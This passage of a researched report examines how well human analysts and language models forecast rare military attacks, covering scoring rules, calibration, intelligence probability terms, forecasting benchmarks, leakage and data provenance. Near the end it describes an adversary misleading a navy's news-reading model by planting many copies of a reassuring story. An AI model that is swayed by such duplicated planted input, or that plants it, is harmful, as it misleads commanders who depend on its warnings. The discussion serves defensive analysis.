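|---|---|---|
| 0% every day | 0.00050 | None |
| 0.05% every day | 0.00050 | None |
| 2.3% on flagged days, 0.003% on others | 0.00049 | 95% |
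| 90% on flagged days, 0.003% on others | 0.016 | 95% |

A system that never warns scores 0.0005, which looks close to perfect, so a developer could truthfully publish that score for software that detects nothing. A system that catches 95% of attacks and gives well-calibrated probabilities improves on that score by only about 2%, because even when it correctly warns of an attack, the probability it gives is 2.3%, far below the ideal of 1.

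The Brier score does penalize overstated probabilities, as the last row shows. Displaying 90% on days when the true chance is 2.3% makes the score more than 30 times worse than never warning. Yet this system flags exactly the same days as the other system that flags attacks. The ROC area is about 0.965 for both, because it does not depend on the size of the stated probabilities or on how rare attacks are. A buyer who saw only the ROC area would not learn that 98% of the alarms are false.

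### Too few attacks to check

Suppose a system has issued five warnings at 90%, and attacks followed three of them. That is 60%, which looks like serious overconfidence. But a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly or worse about 8% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

Five correct warnings out of five would prove little about whether a system's 90% warnings can be trusted. If attacks follow only 60% of such warnings in the long run, there is still about an 8% chance that attacks will follow all five.

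More warnings would make a system's stated probabilities easier to check, but they accumulate slowly. If attacks followed 15 of 20 warnings at 90%, there would be good reason to doubt the 90%, because a calibrated system would see 15 or fewer attacks only about 4% of the time. But 20 calibrated warnings at that level would include about 18 attacks, which would take about 99 years at one attack every 2,000 days, or longer if the system misses some. The 4% figure also holds only if the warnings are independent, and several warnings in one crisis are not.

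Many adversaries have never attacked at all, which leaves no successes to count. The rule of three gives an upper limit in that case. If each day has the same independent chance p of an attack, the probability of n quiet days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After ten years (3,650 days) without an attack, a daily chance as high as 1 in 1,217, or about 26% a year, is still plausible, though the true rate may be far lower. Ruling out a daily chance above 1 in 2,000 takes 6,000 quiet days, or more than 16 years. Ruling out one above 1 in 20,000 takes 164 years, during which any government or fleet would change.

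False alarms are easier to check because quiet days are plentiful, but confirming that a system meets a strict standard still takes a long time. For a flag to mean a 50% chance of attack, the system in the table could raise a false alarm on only about 1 quiet day in 2,100. By the same rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 17 years without a false alarm.

### Warnings that change the outcome

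Suppose a system correctly estimates a 30% chance of attack if the fleet stays in port. The commander sends the fleet to sea every time the system gives this warning, which deters half of the attacks that would otherwise have happened. Attacks will then follow only 15% of the warnings, so the system will appear to overstate the risk by a factor of two even though its estimates were correct.

Correcting the system to fit the record would make things worse. It would display 15%, and if the commander considers that too low to justify sailing, the fleet will stay in port and attacks will again follow 30% of the time. The record can also make a mistaken warning look correct, because the adversary may read the sailing as a threat and attack in response.

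One remedy is to state two probabilities, such as 30% if the fleet stays and 15% if it sails. This is also more useful to the commander. But each occasion tests only one of them, and if the commander always sails, the 30% never gets tested.

Lehner and colleagues call this problem the "paradox of warning" and object to using it as a reason not to measure accuracy. They suggest sorting forecasts by whether they clearly affected events, may have done so or clearly did not, and comparing accuracy across the groups. In their study of 144 forecast events, they found no sign of the effect. This is only slightly reassuring for a navy, because eight of the ten publications they scored came from two commercial publishers, Jane's and Stratfor. A subscription report on Sudan is much less likely to change events there than a fleet leaving port is to change an adversary's plans. Attack warnings would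 also be hard to sort this way, because someone would have to know why the adversary held back.

### How accurate human analysts have been

AI forecasts should be compared with those of human analysts, but there are few good measurements of how accurate analysts are. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts.

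The best evidence comes from a Canadian study. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. They worked for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials across the Canadian government. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10, but they left these numbers out of the finished reports. Two outside experts then judged whether the forecast events had happened.

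The results were very good. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the ROC area was 0.94. The Brier score was

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The discrimination term is 76% of the first term, which means the forecasts explained that share of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, with an ROC area of 0.95 compared with 0.91.

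The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they rated unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who have to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers learn not to overstate them.

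The main analysis left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague to judge clearly whether they had come true. Including them with partial scores raised the Brier score to 0.090, which is still good. The researchers' follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, took 3,622 forecasts from reports and could score 2,013 that used words such as "likely". It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy questions explained the result.

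These scores can't be applied to attack warning. A V of 0.240 means that the forecast events happened about 40% or 60% of the time, which is far from 1 day in 2,000. The forecasts covered periods from months to about a year. One published example gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. If nearly all such forecasts end in peace, we can't tell from the record whether the right figure was 10% or 1%.

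American results are more mixed. Many US intelligence products state likelihood only in words, so Lehner and colleagues had several readers estimate the probability each statement implied. Other experts judged the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. Across the ten publications studied, which included two US National Intelligence Estimates, 28 of the 34 events given about an 80% chance happened, but only 7 of the 15 given about a 60% chance did. Lehner and colleagues called this reasonable calibration with slight overconfidence.

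A later study by Stastny and Lehner compared intelligence reports with a classified prediction market, in which US analysts traded on the outcomes of events. The market appeared more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.188 against 0.252 for the reports (lower is better). By that measure the reports did no better than answering 50% to everything, which always scores 0.25. Mandel (2019) argues that the 0.252 is unreliable. Five analysts had inferred the reports' probabilities just after giving their own, and each analyst's own accuracy almost completely predicted the accuracy of the probabilities they attributed to the reports. Their own initial forecasts scored 0.194, about the same as the market.

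The largest study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), gives the worst results. It covers 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and those they gave a numerical 10% chance were true 32% of the time. 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made all their judgements with less certainty.

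This doesn't contradict the Canadian results, because the tasks were so different. The officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions, mostly about current facts, while the Canadian forecasts went through managers and often other experts as each report was written. The survey measures intuition, so it is less relevant to a finished estimate but more relevant to an officer on watch with a few minutes to judge a warning. Attacks given a 10% chance would not necessarily happen a third of the time, because attacks are rare, while true statements are common in a survey. The study's most encouraging finding is that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

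### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors are consistent, someone else can correct them. This is called recalibration. Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian forecasts more extreme with the formula

t = fᵃ / [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ],

where f is the original probability, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. It amounts to raising the odds to the power a. The best value was 2.2, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into about 11 to 1, or 75% into 92%. The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

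They also tried a version that was easier for analysts to use, which moved each forecast to another value on the existing scale. This worked almost as well, with a typical error of 4.6 points. It changed 75% to 90%, 90% to 100%, and 10% to zero. Although the correction improved the average over 1,514 ordinary forecasts, changing 10% to zero would be dangerous in a warning system, where a few forecasts matter most. The forecast of a 1 in 10 chance of war would have become a forecast of no chance, and under the cost-loss rule a zero probability can never justify a precaution, however little it costs.

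The team used the same forecasts to choose the value of 2.2 and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They warn against fitting corrections to small samples, and against using their correction in another organization without first studying that organization's record. Readers who have learned to treat a cautious agency's "likely" as "very likely" would also have to be told about the correction, or they would correct the forecasts a second time.

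Training can also push analysts' confidence in the wrong direction. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* points out that analysts hear many warnings about overconfidence and almost none about underconfidence. Telling the cautious Canadian analysts to be less certain would have made their calibration worse.

Recalibration can't improve discrimination. If a system displays 30% both before attacks and before large exercises, recalibration can change that 30% to 5% or 60%, but both situations will still get the same number. Separating them takes new evidence, such as whether medical services are collecting extra blood.

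A correction learned in peacetime may also fail in a crisis. Suppose a system has made 1,000 forecasts at 10%, 980 in quiet periods and 20 in crises. If 90 of the quiet-period forecasts and 10 of the crisis forecasts came true, 10% came true overall, and the reliability diagram looks perfect even though half of the crisis forecasts came true. The crisis forecasts, which a commander would care about most, are so few that they hardly affect the average.

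Such a gap is likely for several reasons. Attacks are more common in a crisis, so the old base rate is too low. The adversary may turn off radars or send false signals, which changes how strongly each indicator predicts an attack. The commander's own forces also behave differently, and the adversary reacts to them. A navy can plot crisis forecasts separately, but it will have very few of them.

### Probability bands in Directive 203

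Readers can misinterpret even a well-calibrated probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, tries to prevent this through Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts who express likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, each dividing probability into seven bands.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
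|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Shared terms for probability are clearly better than letting each analyst choose their own. But *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that analysts use a wide variety of phrases and may use some differently from the official lists. Mandel and Irwin found that the Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words, and they recommend using numbers.

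The bands are particularly unsuited to rare attacks. The 2.3% chance of attack after a flag falls in the band called "remote" or "almost no chance", and so do the thresholds of 1% to 4% for raising readiness. The ordinary daily risk of 0.05% is below the bottom of the scale, so a flag that raises the risk 46-fold would only move the estimate into the lowest band. Few readers would raise a fleet's readiness on being told that the chance of attack was "remote", even when it was above the threshold for doing so.

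### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from analytic confidence in the judgement, which may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. It does not allow a report to state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that Britain also uses two frameworks for uncertainty, including a standard vocabulary called the Probability Yardstick.

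A commander needs to know how much evidence is behind a probability when there is time to gather more. Suppose two officers each put the chance of attack this week at 5%. One has clear images of every enemy naval base from this morning, and the other has a single report from last week. If the decision is immediate, the commander should treat the two estimates the same. If there is time to send a reconnaissance aircraft, its findings could change the second officer's estimate much more than the first's, so the flight is more useful in the second case.

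American agencies have struggled to apply the distinction between likelihood and confidence. A National Intelligence University paper, completed in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), found that most agencies used the same three levels of confidence (high, moderate and low) but disagreed on what they meant. All of them put source quality first, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence, which led to the 2015 rule against it. Agencies were still issuing revised guidance in December 2018.

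Part of the trouble is that probability and confidence overlap. The paper's example of a nonsensical judgement is a low-confidence assessment that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow". Evidence that weak can't justify near certainty. However, a low probability with low confidence makes sense for a rare event, because weak evidence should leave the estimate close to the base rate.

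The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had tried long before to express probability and confidence separately. General Samuel Wilson, who became its director in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could state their forecasts in percentages, analysts should be able to as well. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the agency's experiment, which began in January 1976. Selected reports gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was right, and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the source material.

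The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. Those who replied may have had stronger opinions than the rest. In July 1976 the DIA began putting percentages on all the major judgements in its short intelligence notices and dropped the letters, which had been the only sign of how well founded each probability was.

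The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably in some form for two more years. Marchio thinks it faded mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. Some analysts had also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look precise. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, recalled that the percentages "did not always work well", partly because training was poor and nobody consistently tracked how often the judgements were right.

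## How well language models forecast conflict

Researchers have tested language models' probabilities on thousands of questions about elections, prices, weather and wars, a far more thorough check than the DIA made of its percentages. The best systems now score about as well as expert human forecasters on such questions. These scores are weak evidence of how well the systems would warn of an attack, because very few of the questions concern a government that is hiding its plans.

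### Getting a probability from a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. A program gives the model a question, often with recent news articles, and asks for a percentage at the end of the answer. The model doesn't always give a single number. One answer in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) ended with "85–90%". For that study, two researchers read every answer and extracted the probability by hand.

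Another method calculates the forecast from the probabilities that a model computes for its next word. If it gives 12% to "yes" and 48% to "no", the forecast is 12/(12 + 48), or 20%. This figure measures how likely the model is to choose "yes" over "no", and it matches the chance of the event only if the model has been trained so that the two agree. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used this method with a model they had trained for the purpose.

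Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a forecast of 5% in one run and 15% in the next. Averaging several runs reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose each run has a random error of 10 percentage points and also shares an error of 10 points with every other run. The typical total error for one run is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 10.5 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 10. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score of a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 by 6.6%.

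With rare events, one unusual run can determine the average. If nine runs give a 0.1% chance of attack and one gives 20%, the mean is 2.1% but the median is 0.1%. Only the mean exceeds the 1% threshold for raising readiness in the earlier example. Counting yes-or-no answers is even worse, because a model asked for the more likely outcome may answer "no attack" in all ten runs whether the chance is 0.05% or 20%.

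Averaging forecasts from different models removes some of the errors they don't share, but they share many. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events. On the more recent half of the questions, the average correlation between different models' squared errors was 0.62. Agreement among six models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasters.

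Separate answers can also contradict each other. A model might give a 12% chance of attack within a week and 9% within a month, which is impossible because the month includes the week. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. On 1,587 test questions, this lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the contradictions. A model without that training eliminated the contradictions but made the forecasts less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 4%.

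### Training on questions with known outcomes

Developers can also train a model to forecast. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with known answers. The model being trained gives an answer, such as a name, and a probability q that the answer is right. Part of its reward is a version of the Brier score:

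1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong.

If the answer's true chance of being right is c, the average reward for stating confidence q is 2cq − q², which is highest when q equals c. As with the ordinary Brier score, overstating confidence lowers the average reward.

Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct answers damaged its calibration, as expected when its stated probability has no effect on the reward. With only the Brier-style reward, the model explored too little on hard questions. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, stating that probability exactly earns only 0.01 on average, so the model gains almost nothing by attempting an answer. The team combined the two rewards and reported that their small model matched much larger commercial ones on questions from May to August 2025.

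This method would be hard to apply to naval attacks, because newspapers report events and rarely cover a day at sea when nothing happens. A model trained on questions drawn from news could be well calibrated for newsworthy events and still predict far too many attacks.

### Why a good argument doesn't make a good probability

Only a record of outcomes can show whether a model's forecasts are calibrated. A forecast usually comes with several paragraphs of reasoning, which is often good, but a model can write a persuasive case for either answer, and the probability it gives may not follow from that case.

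In the Iran war study, two models gave similar arguments but very different probabilities when asked whether the United Kingdom would become directly involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both relied on the fact that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes, but the published scores imply probabilities of 18% for Claude and 55% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to opposition politicians who wanted to join, and its implied probability was 65%.

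Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, describe a more extreme case. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s and asked for a forecast. The answer mentioned the main risk to the forecast, that a currency reform could stop the rise, but then continued "But following the trend" and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. Checking only whether the answer had considered that risk would not have revealed the error.

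In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) found that a model's stated confidence did not predict when it would beat an existing forecast. The areas under the ROC curve were between 0.46 and 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

The reasoning that accompanies a model's forecast is still worth keeping. When Yuan and colleagues removed it from their method for reconciling forecasts, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning evidently contains information that helps correct the forecast probability, and an analyst may be able to use it the same way.

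### Scores against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main public comparison of language models with human forecasters. Its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, "market" questions come from prediction markets, and software generates "dataset" questions from databases such as ACLED, which records armed conflict. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

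Language models have closed most of the gap in accuracy with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's later article, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the difference at 0.017 and projected that it would vanish around November 2026. By July 2026 the institute was reporting that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the system from Cassi AI, and 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI. These values mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than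 with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The company has an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters in the first sample and the latest models answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which should help settle the matter.

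The ranking also depends on the type of question. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters still led on market questions that April, scoring 80.3 to AI's 75.8 (higher is better). AI did best on dataset questions, which often reward careful use of a long historical series.

Even a good score on market questions may show little independent skill, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 11. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than a program that simply copied the price would have done. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none had reliably beaten the price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

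Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a commentary from July 2026, estimated a score of about 31 for the best AI systems and 36 for the top professionals, and expected parity in about six months. What the questions were about matters more to a navy than whether AI is slightly behind or level, because no prediction market offers a price on an attack that only a few officers in another country know about.

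### When a weaker forecast still helps

Headquarters usually already have an estimate, even if it is only the base rate. Li, Li and Cong tested whether models given only the question could improve on a base rate. On Polymarket questions resolved after June 2025, forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of 11% to 15%. Newer versions were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

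These figures probably understate what models can do with current news. They are also weak evidence about conflict forecasting, since only 34 of the questions concerned geopolitics. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on those questions and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but a few confident mistakes could explain the difference in such a small sample.

A forecast can be less accurate than the existing one and still improve it. Tiwari and colleagues combine an outside forecast g with a model's forecast f as

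combined forecast = g + λ(f − g),

where λ is the weight on their disagreement. If a market gives 70%, a model gives 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best λ depends on whether the model tends to disagree in the right direction. If the market is usually too high when the model is lower, moving towards the model helps, even if the model is often wrong by more.

The team tested four openly available models on 4,974 questions without giving them access to news. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecasts. Combining all four models with those forecasts improved the forecasts' score by 3.35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. The models' total weight averaged 0.20 where few people had contributed to the outside forecast, and 0.03 where many had. A later test on 1,173 new questions found a gain of similar size, but its confidence interval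 included zero.

Seeing the outside estimate before forecasting cut the models' added value by about half, presumably because it pulled their answers towards that estimate. A staff that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore ask for it before telling the model what the analysts think.

Finding the right λ requires many resolved forecasts of the same kind. On the study's 72 conflict questions, drawn from ACLED, the score improved from 0.155 to 0.149, which is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to rely on. For attacks by a particular navy, there would be almost no outcomes to learn from, so λ would have to come from judgment or from forecasts on other subjects.

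### More capable models can do worse

Merrill and colleagues found a class of questions on which stronger models make worse forecasts. They used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer players build empires, trade and fight. They paused each game, described its state to 28 models, and asked them to forecast ranges for quantities such as a player's future treasury or territory.

At the shortest horizon, more capable models tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation of +0.67 between general capability and accuracy. The correlation was −0.42 at the longest horizon, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. These models raised their upper estimates to follow rapid growth, and the estimates were far too high when a war or another shock ended that growth.

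To find the cause, the team simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure stopped them. Stronger models again did worse (correlation −0.62). They did better on series with straight-line growth and similar crashes (+0.61). The problem therefore came from accelerating growth followed by a reversal, and the same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Telling a model what the numbers represented helped in some of these cases but made no difference for hyperinflation.

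During a naval exercise, the number of ships at sea could rise quickly and then fall when the exercise ends. If an adversary has 10 ships at sea one week, 20 the next and 40 the week after, a strong model may put its upper estimate for the following month far above anything the fleet could sustain. Nobody has tested this publicly, and the effect might be smaller if the model has information on the fleet's total size.

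The effect disappeared when the researchers scored yes-or-no questions with the Brier score. On those questions, stronger models did better in the game even at the longest horizon, with a correlation of +0.45. The problem might therefore affect forecasts of how large a build-up will become but not forecasts of whether an attack will come within seven days. A navy that tested its model only on yes-or-no questions would miss the problem. The game also provides no evidence about how well models read an opponent's intent, because its questions concern territory and money, not other players' plans.

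### Forecasting the Iran war

The closest public evidence on forecasting an attack comes from the first days of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6 and wrote 42 questions with checkable outcomes. For each moment, they gave five models news articles dated before it, from 158 articles for the first moment to 1,787 for the last. Each model answered each question once. They counted an event as having happened if it occurred by the time they wrote their paper, which left at least a week for it to occur.

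The score for each question is 1 minus the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so an 80% forecast scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. The average score was 0.72.

| Theme | Questions | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 | Will gas prices rise after Qatar halts production? |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | Will the United States strike Iranian territory? |
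| Crossing of thresholds | 13 | 0.67 | Will the United Kingdom become directly involved? |
| Political signals | 7 | 0.67 | Will Iran's new leadership escalate rather than negotiate? |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics involving several governments. That is plausible, and it would be a problem for attack warning, which depends on judging intent. But the questions also differed in difficulty, since it is easy to predict that gas prices will rise when a major exporter stops producing, and only seven questions were political.

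The models did worst on a political decision, whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments after strikes damaged its Natanz nuclear facility. The scores imply that the five models gave this a probability of between 66% and 95%, but it had not happened by the cutoff. Claude's answer described a formal withdrawal as unlikely but still gave a probability of about 66%, perhaps because "commitments" could mean something looser than the treaty.

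Unlike the Brier score, the scoring rule rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect to score 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. The average score is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If 28 of the 42 events happened, answering "100%" to every question would have scored 0.67. Li, Li and Zhou state that they did not intend the study as a forecasting benchmark, and they treat the numbers as support for their reading of the models' reasoning.

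Only the first of the 11 moments came before the fighting. On February 27, the day before the attack, the models put the chance of US strikes on Iran at 75% to 90%, far above the base rate of 1 in 2,000. A model could have done well by repeating what it had read. The United States had openly assembled a very large force and threatened to use it, and the articles included a source's estimate of a "90% chance" of military action.

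The same models' forecasts were less certain when the question changed to whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. GPT-5.4 put the probability at about 60%, though it had also given a 75% probability of strikes. The two forecasts can both be right, since a government can negotiate until the day it attacks. But a commander who saw only the diplomacy forecast might wait, when the strike forecast would have led them to prepare for war. GPT-5.4 and Gemini had given considerable weight to reports of "significant progress" in talks in Geneva, while Claude put more weight on the deployed forces.

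The study can't measure false alarms because the researchers chose moments when something dramatic happened, partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly. To judge whether 80% was a good forecast, we would also need the models' forecasts for build-ups that ended peacefully. The five models were given the same articles before the same war, so their results amount to little more than a single test.

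### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model being tested has access to information from after the date of the forecast, most obviously through its training. A model trained in 2026 has read many accounts of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, so asking it to forecast the invasion from evidence available that March tests its memory. The studies of the Iran war and of Polymarket both cite evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know the outcome fails to reproduce real ignorance. The instruction changes what the model writes, but the associations it learned remain and can still affect which evidence it gives weight to.

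The usual remedy is to ask only about events after the model's training data ends, but the dates are easy to get wrong. Li, Li and Cong treat questions resolved from June 30, 2025 onward as safely outside the training data of all four Claude models, but their table gives later training cutoffs for three of the four, including January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. The scores on recent questions could therefore reflect memory as well as forecasting skill. The effect may be small, since the Claude models did no better on questions resolved before 2025, where memory should have helped most.

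Search can also leak answers to a model. Chandak and colleagues explain that a search engine's date filter can fail because editors update old articles and because later events influence which pages rank highly. They instead used fixed monthly copies of news sites and gave the model nothing from the last month before a question's outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches superforecasters, reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past questions, against the superforecasters' 0.111, but that 1.65% of the system's search results contained leaked information. Though that share is small, one article can be enough to reveal an answer. The system's live test avoided this problem but covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market price.

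The Iran study appears to have a leak of its own. One question, set on February 28 before Iran had responded to the strikes, was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer listed missile attacks on US bases in five countries as having already happened. It also named the new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to March 3. Claude put the probability of retaliation at 95%, the highest of the five forecasts. The war began after Claude's training ended, so the information probably came from an article that an editor had updated without changing the date. The other four answers show no sign of this information, although all five models were supposed to receive the same articles.

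Leakage is especially troublesome for attack warning. Nearly every well-documented naval attack is in the training data, so a developer can't use past attacks to show that a model would have predicted them. Changing the names of the countries and ships may not be enough if the sequence of events is recognizable. Future attacks would avoid this problem, but they are too rare to provide a reliable test.

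### From public questions to naval warning

Most of the differences between public forecasting questions and naval warning make the public questions easier. One is that their outcomes are split much more evenly between yes and no, as they were for the Canadian analysts' questions. The base-rate score of 0.216 on Polymarket implies that either about 32% or about 68% of the events happened. A model can do well on such questions without having to distinguish a 1 in 2,000 chance from a 1 in 50 chance.

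Conflict questions drawn from databases are somewhat closer to attack warning, but they usually concern the number of violent events in a place that already has many. In such places, last month's count is a good guide to next month's, but it doesn't help predict the first attack by a navy that has been at peace for forty years.

A navy has information that public models lack, such as intercepted messages and images of enemy ports. This information could make its forecasts better than any in the public tests, but it could also make them worse, because a model trained mainly on public text was trained on few raw intelligence reports and may give them too much or too little weight. Public tests can't show which effect is larger.

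Warning also requires a forecast to change quickly as reports arrive. The Iran study cites EvolveCast, an earlier test in which models revised their forecasts inconsistently and by too little when given new evidence. Such a model could give a sensible probability on Monday and barely change it by Thursday, even if submarines had sailed in the meantime.

The largest difference between attack warning and most other forecasting is deception. Few people try to mislead forecasters about next month's gas price, but a government planning a surprise attack will try to look peaceful. Suppose a government holds talks in 80% of the crises in which it does not plan to attack and 60% of those in which it does. The likelihood ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so news of talks should lower a 50% chance of attack to 43%. A model that has learned from ordinary diplomacy might treat the talks as much stronger evidence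 of peace, with a ratio of 0.2, and lower the chance to 17%.

An adversary that knew a navy's model used news reports could mislead it at little expense by placing reassuring stories in many outlets. If the model treated twenty versions of one planted story as twenty separate reports, its estimated probability of attack could fall almost to zero while the adversary's fleet was loading live weapons.

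## Tracing where the data came from

A provenance record would show that twenty versions of a planted story all came from one source. It is also needed when nobody is trying to deceive, because an honest report can be years out of date or reach headquarters several times by different routes.

### What a provenance record must hold

| Part of the record | What it should hold | What can go wrong without it |
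|---|---|---|
| Source | The person or sensor that made the original observation, and how reliable it has been | A port worker's guess carries as much weight as a satellite image |
| Collection time | When the person or sensor made the observation | An old observation passes for a new one |
| Processing | Each translation, merger or summary, and the person or software version responsible | Nobody can find the step that caused an error, or the other reports it affected |
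| Dependence | The earlier reports that this one draws on | One observation counts several times |

The date when data was collected is easy to confuse with the dates when it was labeled or edited. Suppose a satellite photographs a base in 2013, an analyst labels the photo in 2014, and a clerk corrects the spelling of the base's name in 2026. The screen may then show "updated 2026", which is when the file last changed, but the newest evidence about the base is 13 years old.

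Ordinary processing destroys much of this information. When a program copies records into a new system, it may keep only the fields its designers planned for, drop any free-text remarks, and stamp everything with the date of the copy. A summary can merge two sources into one sentence, as in the example of the hospital ship. Translation defeats a common check for duplicates, which compares short codes, called hashes, computed from the exact text of each document. Changing one letter changes the hash, so the check won't match a Russian newspaper story with its English translation.

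AI models need provenance records too, because their errors often come from their training data. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Military Times reported that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the system had been trained on the wrong data. A record of what the training images showed would have given users a reason to doubt that confidence figure.

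Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, the director of naval intelligence, raised the same concern in January 2025, according to Nextgov's *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data* (2025). He said the data source for AI "has to be trusted and curated", and the hardest part of fusion was picking the right source. He wanted rules for deciding which data set to trust most. Such rules help when two sources disagree, but they can't be used to detect when two sources agree only because both repeat a third.

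### Three reports from one source

Suppose the chance of an attack in the coming week is 1%. Three reports then arrive that the adversary's submarines are loading live torpedoes: one from an allied intelligence service, one from a newspaper and one from a diplomat. Each is ten times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming. If the three are independent, the odds of attack become

(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000/99,

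which is a probability of about 91%.

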